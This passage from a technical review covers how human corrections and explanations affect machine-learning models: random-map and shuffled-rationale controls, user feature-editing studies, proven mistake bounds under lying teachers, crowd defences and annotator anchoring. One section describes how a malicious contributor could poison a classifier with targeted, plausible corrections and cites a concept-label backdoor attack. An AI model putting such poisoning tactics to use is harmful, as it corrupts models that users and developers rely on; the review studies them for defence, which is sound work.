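Human maps beat random noise on every task with every network. On faces, though, noise alone produced nearly half the gain. Boyd and colleagues write that reversed maps did worse than no maps on all three tasks, but on faces they did worse with only one of the three networks.

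The fixed spot tests whether people need to mark each image separately, which random maps cannot test. It beat the human maps on faces because the researchers had aligned and cropped the photographs so that the informative features were always in the middle. For these photographs, one general instruction would have replaced thousands of annotations. The fixed spot did not help with irises or X-rays, where the relevant region moves from image to image.

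### Written reasons

Researchers have run similar controls on text, mostly with written explanations of the correct label instead of corrections. *ExpBERT* (2020) replaced the words of the explanations with random words on two tasks. On the first, the score was 52.9 without explanations, 56.4 with random words and 63.5 with the real explanations, so a third of the gain did not depend on what the explanations said. On the second, random words had no effect (49.6 against 49.7), and real explanations raised the score to 52.4.

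Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and to write out a reason. For comparison, they also trained models on shuffled reasons, so that each example came with another example's reason. With 1,000 training examples, the real reasons raised one model's accuracy by 2.0 points on questions where common shortcuts give the wrong answer, while shuffled reasons lowered it by 2.5. The pattern was the same on all but one of their tests, where the model was close to guessing. The content of an explanation therefore seems to matter, but with more training data even the real reasons often made models rely more on shortcuts, so explanations may still not be worth collecting.

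Later studies with language models also found that real explanations work better than random ones, but the size of the advantage depends on how researchers construct the random ones. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), models fine-tuned on real explanations consistently did better than models fine-tuned on random words. Models trained on random words improved when the words came from explanations of examples with the same score, because those words still carried some information about the label.

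*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) examined explanations attached to examples in a model's prompt, without further training. Swapping explanations between examples of the same task had mixed effects, while substituting explanations from another domain consistently lowered performance. A swapped explanation may still describe the task correctly, so a control that only shuffles explanations within a task can underestimate how much their content contributes.

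## What corrections from real users have done to accuracy

Simulated faulty masks and random cues only approximate annotators' mistakes. Real users' mistakes depend on what they know about the task and what the screen shows them, and many users keep adjusting a model until it looks right. Experiments that trained models on real users' input had conflicting results. Some users clearly improved their models' accuracy, while others had no effect or lowered it slightly.

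### Removing words one at a time

In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) let people choose which words a classifier could use to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The 25 participants were university researchers and students with some training or experience in machine learning. Each received a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) that had been trained on 400 reviews and initially used about 6,460 words and short phrases.

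Participants went through the 56 features that were most informative about the labels. For each one, they saw ten snippets of reviews that contained it and the classifier's F1 scores with and without it, measured on a development set of 100 other reviews. If a participant called the feature irrelevant, the system removed it and retrained the classifier, but calling it relevant changed nothing.

Participants removed an average of 28 of the 56 features. F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 test reviews. Wu and colleagues report that the fall was not statistically significant, although the standard deviation they give (0.019 across 25 people) would normally imply that it was. Either way, there is no sign of improvement on the test reviews. Some participants ended up with a better classifier, but the researchers found nothing in their choices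 that explained it, and even these participants' scores fluctuated during the process.

The displayed score was part of the problem. Removing one feature out of 6,460 should hardly affect a random forest, yet the two scores differed by 0.04 to 0.05 on average, or roughly four or five of the 100 reviews being classified differently. Much of that difference was probably chance, and a user who relies on such a score adapts the classifier to those particular reviews.

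Participants relied more on their own sense of the words, however. They removed 55% of the features when the score favoured removal and 47% when it favoured keeping them. In a separate experiment, 100 crowd workers judged words with artificial scores, and Wu and colleagues fitted this formula to their answers:

$$
\log\frac{P(\text{relevant})}{P(\text{irrelevant})} = -1.30 + 1.06\,\Delta S + 3.46\,|P| - 0.62\,\Delta S\,|P|
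$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the displayed advantage of keeping the word and $|P|$ is the strength of its positive or negative rating in a dictionary, both rescaled for comparison. Sentiment strength mattered about three times as much as the displayed advantage, and the practitioners' answers gave a similar result.

This is a poor way to judge the 56 features. A neutral-sounding word made the list because it predicted the label in 400 reviews. That may be a coincidence in a small sample, or the word may be a useful cue despite how it sounds, as "problems" was in the product reviews. Neither the sound of the word nor a score from 100 reviews is a reliable way to tell which.

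A user who corrects one prediction can't see the other cases the correction affects. Suppose "funny" occurs in 30 positive reviews and 10 negative ones, and the classifier gets one of the negative ones wrong ("the only funny thing is the poster"). Removing the word may fix that review, but it also removes evidence the classifier could use for the 30 positive ones. A word's value also depends on which other words the classifier still has, and that changes with every edit.

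Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations to see whether the result held more widely. The simulated users accepted or rejected a change based on the words' sentiment, the development score, or the practitioners' mixture of both. They edited the classifier in one of three ways:

- They deleted words or phrases.
- They replaced a word with longer phrases containing it, such as "destroy" with "destroy terrorism" and "destroy the movie".
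- They took the most badly misclassified document and changed its features until the classifier got it right.

On average, no method of judging or editing reliably changed accuracy. Repairing one document at a time was not significantly worse than the other two methods, although the researchers had expected it to do the most harm. Edits helped slightly when there were 500 examples for training and development, and did slight harm when there were 5,000. They also helped classifiers with extremely strong regularisation, but these remained worse than unedited ordinary classifiers.

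The participants corrected a list of features without seeing an explanation of any prediction. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that better information might lead to better edits, and they limit their conclusion to feature selection for text.

News readers who edited their own interest profiles had similar results. Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007), in *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, built YourNews, a personalised news system that let people view and change the profile behind their recommendations. A blog post, *Explicit vs. implicit data for news personalization* (2007), quotes their conclusion that all objective performance measures, including recommendation quality, were lower on average with editable profiles. Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky (2007), in *NewsMe*, also advise caution after testing a second editable system, though the two studies share an author.

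A lack of subject knowledge is unlikely to explain this result, because readers know their own interests better than anyone. But they may not know which profile entries help a system find what they like to read.

### Feedback that repeats the training data

A user can also harm a model by agreeing with it. Suppose a word predicts high ratings in the training data purely by chance. The system shows the word as important to the user, who finds this plausible and confirms it. The system then treats the confirmation as new evidence, so the same coincidence counts twice. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, call this double use of data. They point out that a separate validation set doesn't prevent this if users see its results and act on them, because it then becomes more training data. The development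 set in the film-review experiment was used in this way.

Their remedy is to work out what the user knew before seeing the model's estimate. The model is a linear regression that predicts star ratings from the words in a review and gives many words a weight of exactly zero. For each word, the method has four steps:

1. The model calculates the probability *m*, based on the training data, that the word is relevant, and shows it to the user.
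2. The user combines *m* with their own knowledge and answers with a probability *u*.
3. The system assumes that the user combined the two by Bayes' theorem, and solves for the user's own contribution *A*.
4. The system updates the model with *A* instead of *u*.

The assumption in the third step is

$$
u = \frac{A\,m}{A\,m + (1-A)(1-m)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{A}{1-A} = \frac{u/(1-u)}{m/(1-m)}.
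$$

If the model's probability is 0.70 and the user also answers 0.70, *A* is 0.5, which is no evidence either way. A system that treated this answer as independent evidence would raise the probability to 0.84. The next table applies the same arithmetic to participants' average answers for three keywords. It treats each word separately, but the real system updates all the words together.

| Keyword | Model's estimate *m* | Users' answer *u* | Users' own evidence *A* | Result if *u* counts as independent | Result with the user model |
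|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "buy this" | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| "heavy" | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| "recommend" | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

For "heavy", treating the answer as independent lowers the probability even though the users wanted to raise it.

Daee and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews of kitchen products, with 500 training reviews, 4,649 test reviews and 824 possible keywords. They recruited 48 students and researchers to judge 70 of the keywords with sliders, and excluded three who had skipped most questions or rushed. The sliders all started at zero for 23 of the remaining participants and at the model's estimates for the other 22.

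Without feedback, the mean squared error on the test reviews was 1.835. Feedback taken at face value reduced it to 1.749 in the group that saw no estimates and 1.744 in the group that saw them. The user model reduced the error in the second group to 1.705 and improved the predictions for all 22 participants. Real users' feedback therefore helped even when the system counted some evidence twice, but the user model increased the gain by about 40%.

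It is less certain that the extra gain came from undoing double use. Ten of the 22 participants said they had not paid much attention to the model's estimates. If so, their answers were already largely independent of those estimates, with little to undo, yet the user model improved their predictions too. They may have been influenced without noticing. But the method also gives users' answers more weight when they disagree with the model, as in the "recommend" example, and this could help by itself.

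The user model probably also overcorrects. Participants' answers correlated with the model's estimates at 0.46 when participants saw the estimates and at 0.33 when they did not. The 0.33 can't come from copying, so it presumably reflects words that people and the model both judged correctly. After the correction, the correlation was −0.02. The method therefore seems to have removed genuine agreement along with the copying, though Daee and colleagues take the result as a success.

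### Feedback that improved the model

The most encouraging evidence on lay users' choice of words comes from a study of 43 people, mostly students, none with a background in machine learning. Wong, Oberst and colleagues first reported it in *End-User Feature Labeling* (2011), and Das, Moore and colleagues analysed the same participants' input with more learning methods in a 2013 paper of the same title. Each participant received 24 newsgroup messages labelled by topic (computers, things for sale, medicine or space) and had 12 minutes to highlight whatever would help a computer recognise each topic. They saw no predictions or explanations, so they were giving rationales rather than corrections. They marked an average of 32 words, phrases or combinations.

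Das and colleagues compared three ways of using these marks, with only the 24 labelled messages as training data. The first was naive Bayes, which estimates how often each word occurs in each topic. It treats a mark as extra, imagined occurrences of the word, which real data can later outweigh. The second gives a training message more weight in classifying a new message if the new message contains words the user linked to the training message's topic. The third was a support vector machine (SVM), which fits a boundary between topics. It gives marked words larger values and adds an artificial document for each mark. All three methods did significantly better with the participants' marks than without them, and naive Bayes did best.

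F1 was up to about 10 points higher when a program with access to all the labels chose the most informative words than it was with the users' marks. Some users also made their classifier worse. Wong and colleagues found that this happened more often with the SVM, and that the losses were larger.

The program's best word for identifying medicine messages was "writes", which none of the 43 participants marked. The word has nothing to do with medicine and was perhaps common there only because people in that newsgroup quoted each other a lot. A person who leaves it out may be avoiding a shortcut. But the test messages came from the same newsgroups and the same three weeks, so leaving it out could only count as a missed opportunity in the experiment.

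The same participants' marks made results worse when the learning method relied on them too heavily. Das and colleagues also tested semi-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled messages as well. One used the marks to guess labels for those messages and then trained an SVM on the guesses. With ten ideal words per topic, it raised F1 from 0.635 to 0.809, but with the participants' marks it did worse than an SVM that ignored them. A method that used the marks as its only source of supervision did worst of all, although it was among the better methods with ideal words. A misleading word evidently does more damage when the method uses it to label many other messages.

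EluciDebug, an early prototype that let people adjust the words an email classifier used, showed its users explanations. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) found that EluciDebug improved participants' understanding of the system by 52%. Participants corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional learning system. Wu and colleagues report that its F1 score generally rose as participants gave more feedback, but that feedback on words did not always produce the most accurate classifier. They also criticise the system for having no separate development set, so users could have adapted it to the test data without noticing.

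### Describing a fault in words

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) asked users to describe a fault that affects many images at once. The 26 participants were native English speakers with some programming experience, but not necessarily any knowledge of machine learning. They worked with two image classifiers known to rely on shortcuts. One distinguished waterbirds from landbirds partly by the background. The other recognised blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was correlated with gender.

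The interface showed images from one class, with the model's correct predictions on the left and its errors on the right. Users completed the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, then sorted the images by whether they matched the phrase. Users saw the two groups and a score from 0 to 1 for how well the phrase separated errors from correct predictions, and could try other phrases.

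To correct the model, the system applies the phrase to the training images of that class and divides them into those that match, $D_{>}$, and those that don't, $D_{<}$. It then retrains the classifier's last layer to minimise

$$
\max\left\{L(D_{>}),\; L(D_{<})\right\},
$$

where *L* is the average loss in a group. The classifier can no longer make up for failures in one group by doing very well in the other. The table gives the average accuracy and the accuracy in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land.

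| Training | Birds: worst group | Birds: average | Hair: worst group | Hair: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Classes weighted equally | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Participants' phrases (mean) | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Best participant's phrase | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Shortcut labelled in every image | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

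Participants spent an average of less than three minutes on each classifier, and the best of them did about as well as a method that needs a label for the shortcut in every training image. For hair colour, the gain is large even compared with weighting the classes equally, which requires no user. For birds, the average participant's corrections raised accuracy in the worst group by 6 points but lowered average accuracy by 12, which is a poor trade unless the worst group matters a great deal.

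These figures are also optimistic because they use each participant's best phrase, judged by the retrained model's accuracy in the worst group. A working system would have to choose by the score in the interface, which did not always rank the same phrase highest. Many phrases, such as "bird" or "eyes", were useless, and Lee and colleagues report that some users noticed only very obvious faults.

The study did not test random phrases as a control, so retraining alone could explain part of the improvement. A test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, partly addresses this. Phrases that the researchers wrote for 31 classes raised accuracy on the harder images from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Keywords from an automatic method barely changed accuracy on the images they singled out (45.2% before and 44.3% after). The choice of phrase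 seems to matter, although the two tests used different images and neither used phrases from lay users.

### What could explain the opposite results

| Study | What users saw | Effect of their input | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One feature, ten snippets and a score from 100 reviews | Removes the feature completely | Similar reviews | No gain, possibly a small loss |
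| Daee and colleagues | 70 words, with the model's estimates for about half the users | Changes the probability that a word is relevant | Similar reviews | Error down by 5% to 7% |
| Das and colleagues | 24 labelled messages and no model output | Varies with the learning method | Similar messages | Gain or loss, depending on the method |
| Lee and colleagues | Correct and incorrect predictions side by side, and a score for each phrase | Rebalances training between two groups of images | Groups in which the shortcut fails | Large gains in the worst group, lower average accuracy |

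The weight a system gives to its users' input is the best-supported explanation for why corrections sometimes raise accuracy and sometimes lower it. Das and colleagues fed the same people's marks into different learning methods. Methods that treated the marks as hints improved, while two that relied on them heavily got worse. The effects of other differences are harder to separate because the studies differed in several ways at once.

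In the film-review experiment, users could only remove features. Keeping a feature changed nothing, so the system made no use of what users knew about good evidence, and every mistaken removal was final. The kitchen-product experiment had a similar number of training reviews (500, compared with 400), but its users could raise or lower a word's probability and skip words they were unsure about. This may be why feedback helped only in the kitchen-product experiment, although the two studies also used different models.

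The amount of training data probably matters too. Highlighting "space shuttle" adds a lot to a classifier trained on six messages about space, but very little to one trained on thousands. Wu and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this, since edits helped the classifiers with the least data.

The meaning of a negative result depends on the test data. Three of the four studies in the table tested their models on data much like the training data. Even perfect corrections can lower accuracy on such data, as they did in the two-feature example. The film-review result is therefore good evidence that people are bad at tuning a classifier for data like its training data, but little evidence about whether they can remove a shortcut. *Clarify* and the DeepFuse experiment with twelve developers tested shortcut removal directly, using shortcuts that the researchers already knew about.

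Most of these studies also compare users' input with no input, although the same people could have spent the time labelling more examples. Wu and colleagues suspect that labelling would often be a better use of that time. Das and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a word took about a fifth as long as labelling a document, which favours feedback on words when data are scarce. Kulesza and colleagues made the comparison with real users and found an advantage for explanations, but they measured how efficiently people corrected mistakes, not the classifier's final accuracy.

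## Malicious corrections and what can be guaranteed against them

The users in these experiments were presumably all trying to improve the model. A malicious correction is one made to damage it. The same mark can be malicious or an honest mistake, depending only on the person's aim. For example, an annotator might mistakenly mark "broke" as a wrong reason in a negative review of a lamp because she thinks the customer must have dropped it. The correction would be malicious if the lamp's seller marked the same word so that the classifier would stop counting such complaints as negative.

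The seller can also concentrate his wrong marks where they matter most to him, whereas random mistakes would be more spread out. If his lamps account for 2% of the reviews and the classifier gets every one of them wrong, its overall accuracy falls by at most two points, which a team could easily attribute to chance. He can also favor marks that a colleague would find reasonable, so reviewing his corrections one by one may reveal nothing.

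Some harmful feedback contains no false statement. *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (2018) considers a learner that proposes rules from a fixed list, while a teacher answers each wrong proposal with a case that the rule gets wrong. If the teacher picks these cases at random, the number the learner needs grows with the logarithm of the list's length. A hostile teacher who always picks the least informative case can make it grow with the length itself. For a list of a million rules, ignoring constant factors, the learner needs about twenty cases from the random teacher but can need a million from the hostile one. In explanatory interactive learning, the equivalent is a user who corrects only the faults that don't matter, or only one of two shortcuts the model relies on.

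Any claim about safety depends on what the contributor knows and controls. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar et al., 2020) describes a range of attackers, from the weakest, who only flips labels at random, to the strongest, who knows all the data and the learning algorithm. For explanatory interactive learning, it is reasonable to assume that contributors control only their own corrections but see the model's predictions and explanations. Seeing these helps an attacker, who can check after each update whether the damage is done and adjust the next correction.

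### The missing experiments

No published experiment seems to have tested how malicious corrections of saliency maps affect a neural network. Friedrich and colleagues simulated useless and incomplete masks, and Ghitu and colleagues attribute the faulty masks they tested to human error or inaccurate automatic labelling. The face experiments by Pesenti and colleagues studied only order effects. *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (2023), in which people help an AI agent with its task, warns that users could deliberately give wrong help, but leaves malicious feedback to future work.

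Tests with careless feedback give at best a lower limit on the harm that malicious feedback could do. Useless masks alone greatly reduced the accuracy of the influence penalty, and an attacker could also mark the digit or the garment, which those masks never covered.

The nearest published work concerns concept bottleneck models. *CAT* (2024) describes an attack that tampers with concept labels and is meant to leave the model working normally except in chosen cases. *Guarding the Gate* (2024) proposes a defence. In this work, the attacker alters training data and does not respond to any explanation.

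### A form of feedback with proofs

Guarantees exist for one kind of interactive learning, discriminative feature feedback. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) defined it as a series of rounds. In each round, the learner predicts a label for a new example and gives its reason by showing an earlier example with that label. The teacher does nothing unless the prediction is wrong, in which case the teacher supplies the correct label and names a feature that separates the two examples.

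In their illustration, the learner sees a seahorse, calls it a mammal and shows a horse. The teacher replies that the seahorse is a fish and that, unlike the horse, it lives in water. This feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses, not all fish from all mammals.

Suppose the horse was the first animal the learner saw, so that "mammal" is its default answer. Learning might then go like this:

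1. After the seahorse, the learner adds a rule that animals living in water are fish.
2. A dolphin fits the rule, so the learner calls it a fish and shows the seahorse. The teacher replies that it is a mammal and gives milk. The rule now covers animals that live in water and do not give milk.
3. A robin fits no rule, so the learner calls it a mammal and shows the horse. The teacher replies that it is a bird and has feathers, which becomes a second rule.

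After three mistakes, the learner classifies trout, whales, cows and sparrows correctly.

A mistake bound is an upper limit on the number of wrong predictions a learner will make, however many examples it sees. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the examples fall into *m* groups, that each group has a single label, and that one feature is enough to separate any two groups with different labels. The learner then makes at most *m*² mistakes, or 16 for the four groups above (land mammals, marine mammals, fish and birds). Every mistake adds one condition to a rule or starts a new rule with one condition. No group gets more than one rule, and a rule can't have more than *m* conditions, because each added condition excludes at least one more group. The bound doesn't depend on the number of available features, which can even be infinite. In one run on descriptions of 101 animals, with separating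 features chosen at random, the learner made 14 mistakes.

### What each lie can cost

The *m*² bound requires a perfect teacher. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) allows exceptions, which are answers whose label or feature does not fit the groups. An exception may come from a slip, a lie or an unusual animal such as a platypus. The proofs hold whatever the cause, so they cover malicious teachers.

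The learner can immediately reject a feature that doesn't separate the two animals in front of it. A feature that separates them but misrepresents their groups is harder to detect. If the teacher had said that the dolphin, unlike the seahorse, is longer than a metre, the answer would have been true, but the rule for fish would exclude tuna. The learner would call the next tuna a mammal and, after adding a new rule for it, would get the next dolphin wrong.

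Researchers analyse two cases. In the adversarial case, examples come in any order and up to *k* exceptions can occur at the worst possible moments. In the stochastic case, examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and exceptions occur at a rate of at most *ε*.

For the adversarial case, Dasgupta and Sabato's learner waits before it adds a condition to a rule. It does so only when the teacher has given the same feature against the same earlier example more than *s* times, where *s* is the largest number of exceptions that could agree in this way. It makes at most

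$$
(m+k)\big((s+1)(m-1)+k+2\big)
$$

mistakes. With ten groups and twenty exceptions, the limit is 1,200 if no two exceptions agree and 6,330 if they all do. Coordinated lies therefore weaken the guarantee about fivefold.

When *s* = *k*, this bound grows with the square of the number of exceptions. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, reduced the growth to linear, with a bound of

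$$
m(m-1) + mk.
$$

Her learner acts on every answer immediately but deletes any rule that reaches *m* conditions. Rules start empty, so a rule built only on honest answers never has more than *m* − 1 conditions. Each exception can spoil at most one rule, so the learner creates at most *m* + *k* rules and deletes at most *k*. A rule that survives causes at most *m* − 1 mistakes and a deleted one causes *m*, which adds up to the bound. The learner also doesn't need *k* as an input, a clear advantage when the number of lies is unknown.

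If every group has its own label, a randomised variant makes at most 2*m*(*m* − 1) + 6*k* mistakes on average. The table gives the limits for ten groups, with *s* = *k* for the 2020 bound.

| Exceptions | Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) | Sabato (2022) | Sabato (2022), one group per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 90 | 180 |
| 10 | 2,220 | 190 | 240 |
| 100 | 111,210 | 1,090 | 780 |
| 1,000 | 10,111,110 | 10,090 | 6,180 |

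The stochastic result gives a better long-run guarantee. Suppose 1% of answers are exceptions and there are ten groups. The linear bound still allows 10% of predictions to be wrong however long learning continues, and the 2020 bound for the stochastic case allows a rate about *m*² times the exception rate, which here is about 100% and so guarantees nothing. Sabato proves that a learner can bring its rate of mistakes down to the exception rate, 1%, after a number of examples that grows only polynomially. The learner first collects features from the teacher, then finds the set of rules that best fits a fresh batch of examples using only those features. However, finding the best rules may take far too long, and Sabato leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can do the same.

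All these bounds count every mistake equally. Under the linear bound, twenty lies in a world of ten groups could cause 200 extra mistakes, and the proof doesn't rule out that all 200 involve venomous snakes. This is a serious gap when an attacker wants to cause mistakes on particular cases.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) drops the assumption about groups. Let *d* be the smallest mistake bound that a deterministic learner can achieve without exceptions. A learner that has made *d* + 1 mistakes must have met at least one exception, so it can discard everything and start again. With at most *k* exceptions, it therefore makes at most (*k* + 1)*d* + *k* mistakes. The paper also constructs a problem in which every learner can be forced to make at least (*k* + 1)*d* − *k* − 2 mistakes, so no general method can do much better. The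 attacker in that proof chooses each answer after seeing the learner's earlier behaviour, much like a contributor who watches a model's explanations.

Richer feedback can be both more helpful and more dangerous than labels. In one of their examples, a single unknown feature out of infinitely many determines the label. An adversary can cause mistakes forever if the learner receives only labels, but with feature feedback the learner's first mistake reveals the feature and it makes no others. A lie in that round would lead it to the wrong feature, and with *k* lies the general bound on mistakes rises from 1 to 2*k* + 1.

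### Neural networks and saliency maps

None of these guarantees extends to a neural network that people correct through saliency maps. Sabato's proof works because each exception spoils at most one rule, which the learner can delete. All of a network's predictions depend on the same weights, so a malicious mark on one image can change its predictions on many others, and there is no separate rule to delete.

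The learner's reasons are also reliable by construction, because the earlier example it shows belongs to the rule it has just applied (or to its default answer). Saliency maps have no such guarantee, and Friedrich and colleagues found that different types of map can give conflicting explanations of the same corrected network. The teacher in discriminative feature feedback gives feedback only after a wrong prediction, so it would have almost nothing to correct on the training images of Decoy-MNIST, where nearly every prediction is right.

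Ghitu and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee for neural networks. One version of their method calculates an upper limit on how much the gradient can vary when the marked pixels change within a set distance. If the limit is small enough, changing those pixels within that distance doesn't appreciably change the prediction or its gradient. This certifies that the network ignores the marked pixels, whether or not the mark is correct. If a malicious contributor marks a tumour as irrelevant, the certificate confirms that the network ignores the tumour.

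### Defences

In practice, protection has to come from how a project collects and checks corrections. The available defences have mostly been tested on labels and ratings, so their effect on corrections to explanations remains untested.

A project can limit how much any one person contributes. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies quality ratings from a group of people, some of whom may collude. Its method lets each rater count only a fixed share of items as the best, so a spammer who gives top ratings to half the items gains no more influence than an honest rater who gives them to one in ten. A cap on the number or area of each person's marks would work similarly. It would not stop someone with several accounts, or someone who needs only a few well-placed marks.

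Another limit is to act only on corrections that several people make independently. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey, recommends relying on collective feedback and letting people check their own feedback before the model changes. Checking catches honest mistakes, but a malicious contributor will confirm a false correction. Requiring agreement also means ignoring an annotator who alone knows a relevant fact, such as that a shop's software inserts the word "verified".

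A project can compare contributors only if it keeps their data separate. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that learning can still approach the best possible result when an attacker controls fewer than half the contributors, provided each contributor supplies enough data. Training on the merged data cannot guarantee this, even with a robust method. Adding contributors may not help if each supplies little data, which is a problem for projects whose annotators correct a few dozen images each.

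In an experiment with simulated labelling, *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) added up to 40 saboteurs to 40 ordinary workers and five experts. Two methods that estimate probabilities kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the pool, though their results became more erratic. A weighted majority vote did worst, and it fell below a simple majority vote when saboteurs made up about 30% of the pool.

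Such comparisons assume that honest people resemble one another. Konstantinov and colleagues require all honest sources to follow the same distribution. But honest annotators often mark different reasons, and some of these differences correlate with age and ethnicity. A filter that removes unusual contributors could therefore remove an honest minority while keeping a careful attacker who imitates the majority on most images.

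When attackers may outnumber honest raters, a project's organiser needs to rate some items too. Colluding raters can agree with one another as well as honest ones do, so the organiser can't tell from their ratings alone which group to believe. Steinhardt and colleagues look for large groups of raters who agree. If at least a fifth of the raters are honest, there can be at most five separate groups of that size, and the organiser can rate a few random items and keep the group that matches best. The number of items the organiser must rate does not grow with the number of raters. However, the method requires honest raters to make independent errors, and their errors would not be independent if they shared misconceptions about a model's reasons.

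A project can also test the model on trusted data before accepting a batch of corrections. Data with the same shortcut as the training set are useless for this, as the two-feature example showed. The trusted set must also contain the cases under attack. If these make up 2% of cases, a random sample of 100 contains two on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. It is safer to include extra examples of cases someone might gain from changing, such as reviews of a contributor's own products.

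## How seeing explanations changes annotators' labels and workload

In interactive learning, annotators give labels as well as corrections, and they usually see the model's prediction and explanation before choosing a label. The explanation might help them notice evidence they would have missed, but it might also anchor them to the model's answer.

Anchoring is a particular risk in active learning because the model asks about the examples it is least sure of, so the answers it displays are among its worst. Suppose an annotator working alone would label 65% of these examples correctly, while the model gets 55% right. If she copies the model's answer on a random 30% of them and judges the rest herself, her accuracy is

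$$
0.7 \times 65\% + 0.3 \times 55\% = 62\%.
$$

Her average accuracy falls by only three points, but the effect on the model's errors is much larger. If her own mistakes are unrelated to the model's, she would correct 65% of its errors when working alone and only about 46% when copying. On examples the model gets right, her accuracy rises from 65% to about 76%, which offsets most of the loss in her average. If the model were better than she is, copying would raise her average accuracy, but she would still correct fewer of its errors.

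### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested how explanations affect annotators while a model learns from their labels. They recruited crowd workers to judge from census profiles whether a person earned more or less than $80,000 a year. The analysis covers 36 people, 12 in each of three groups:

- In ordinary active learning, participants saw only the profile.
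- In coactive learning, they also saw the model's prediction and said whether it was right.
- In explainable active learning, they saw the prediction with an explanation of it.

The model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each feature. The explanation was a bar chart of the five features that contributed most to the prediction, colored green if they pointed to a higher income and red if they pointed to a lower one. Another bar showed the base chance, which was negative because most people earn less than $80,000.

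Every participant labelled 20 profiles for an early model and 20 for a late one, in random order. The early model started with two labelled examples and an accuracy of 50% to 55%. The late model had learned from 200 correct labels, and further labels hardly improved it. Each model retrained after every answer. Before the task, participants practised on 20 profiles with feedback, and throughout it they could consult statistics on how income varies with each feature.

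The coactive group is necessary because anyone who sees the explanation also sees the prediction. If the experiment had compared only the first and third groups, an increase in agreement with the model could have come from either. With *a* as the share of labels that match the model's prediction, the middle group splits the difference:

$$
a_{\text{explanation}} - a_{\text{profile}} = \underbrace{(a_{\text{prediction}} - a_{\text{profile}})}_{\text{effect of the prediction}} + \underbrace{(a_{\text{explanation}} - a_{\text{prediction}})}_{\text{effect of the explanation}}.
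$$

| Model | What annotators saw | Model accuracy after 20 labels | Gain in accuracy (points) | Model F1 | Gain in F1 | Labels matching the prediction | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Profile | 67.0% | 13.7 | 0.490 | 0.104 | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Early | Profile and prediction | 64.2% | 11.7 | 0.484 | 0.105 | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| Early | Profile, prediction and explanation | 64.0% | 11.8 | 0.475 | 0.093 | 62.9% | 63.3% |
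| Late | Profile | 80.4% | 0.1 | 0.589 | 0.005 | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Late | Profile and prediction | 80.8% | 0.2 | 0.587 | 0.007 | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| Late | Profile, prediction and explanation | 80.3% | −0.2 | 0.585 | −0.001 | 60.0% | 55.0% |

With the early model, agreement was 7.9 points higher in the explanation group than in the profile group. The prediction accounts for 3.3 of those points and the explanation for 4.6. With the late model, the difference was 12.1 points, 7.9 from the prediction and 4.2 from the explanation. Each percentage in the last two columns comes from only 240 labels, so differences of 4 or 5 points could easily be due to chance.

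The separation is not perfect either, because the explanation group had the extra work of rating every explanation and could also comment on it. Such differences in task design can affect labels even without a model. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that annotators labelled hate speech differently depending on whether the questions appeared on one screen or two.

### Who benefits from an explanation

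The models improved by about the same amount in all three groups. The late model had almost no room to improve, so only the early model could have shown a difference between groups. The early model gained 12 to 14 points, within the 10 to 20 that Ghai and colleagues had expected from a simulation with perfect labels, even though participants got more than a third of the labels wrong.

Ghai and colleagues measured annotators' task knowledge by their accuracy in the practice round. Annotators with high task knowledge labeled more accurately when they saw an explanation with the prediction than when they saw only the prediction, while those with low task knowledge labeled less accurately. The less knowledgeable annotators were also more likely to accept a wrong prediction when it came with an explanation. The researchers found no such effect on how often people wrongly rejected a correct prediction.

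They had expected explanations to help the least knowledgeable people most. The result makes sense in hindsight, because someone who knows how strongly education or age predicts income can check each bar against that knowledge and notice when the model is wrong. Without that knowledge, a person mostly learns from the chart that the prediction has some basis. In the digit-reading experiments by Ford and colleagues, explanations likewise made wrong classifications look slightly more acceptable.

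### Workload, satisfaction and trust

After each model, participants answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The next table shows the averages from *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), a dissertation that includes the study.

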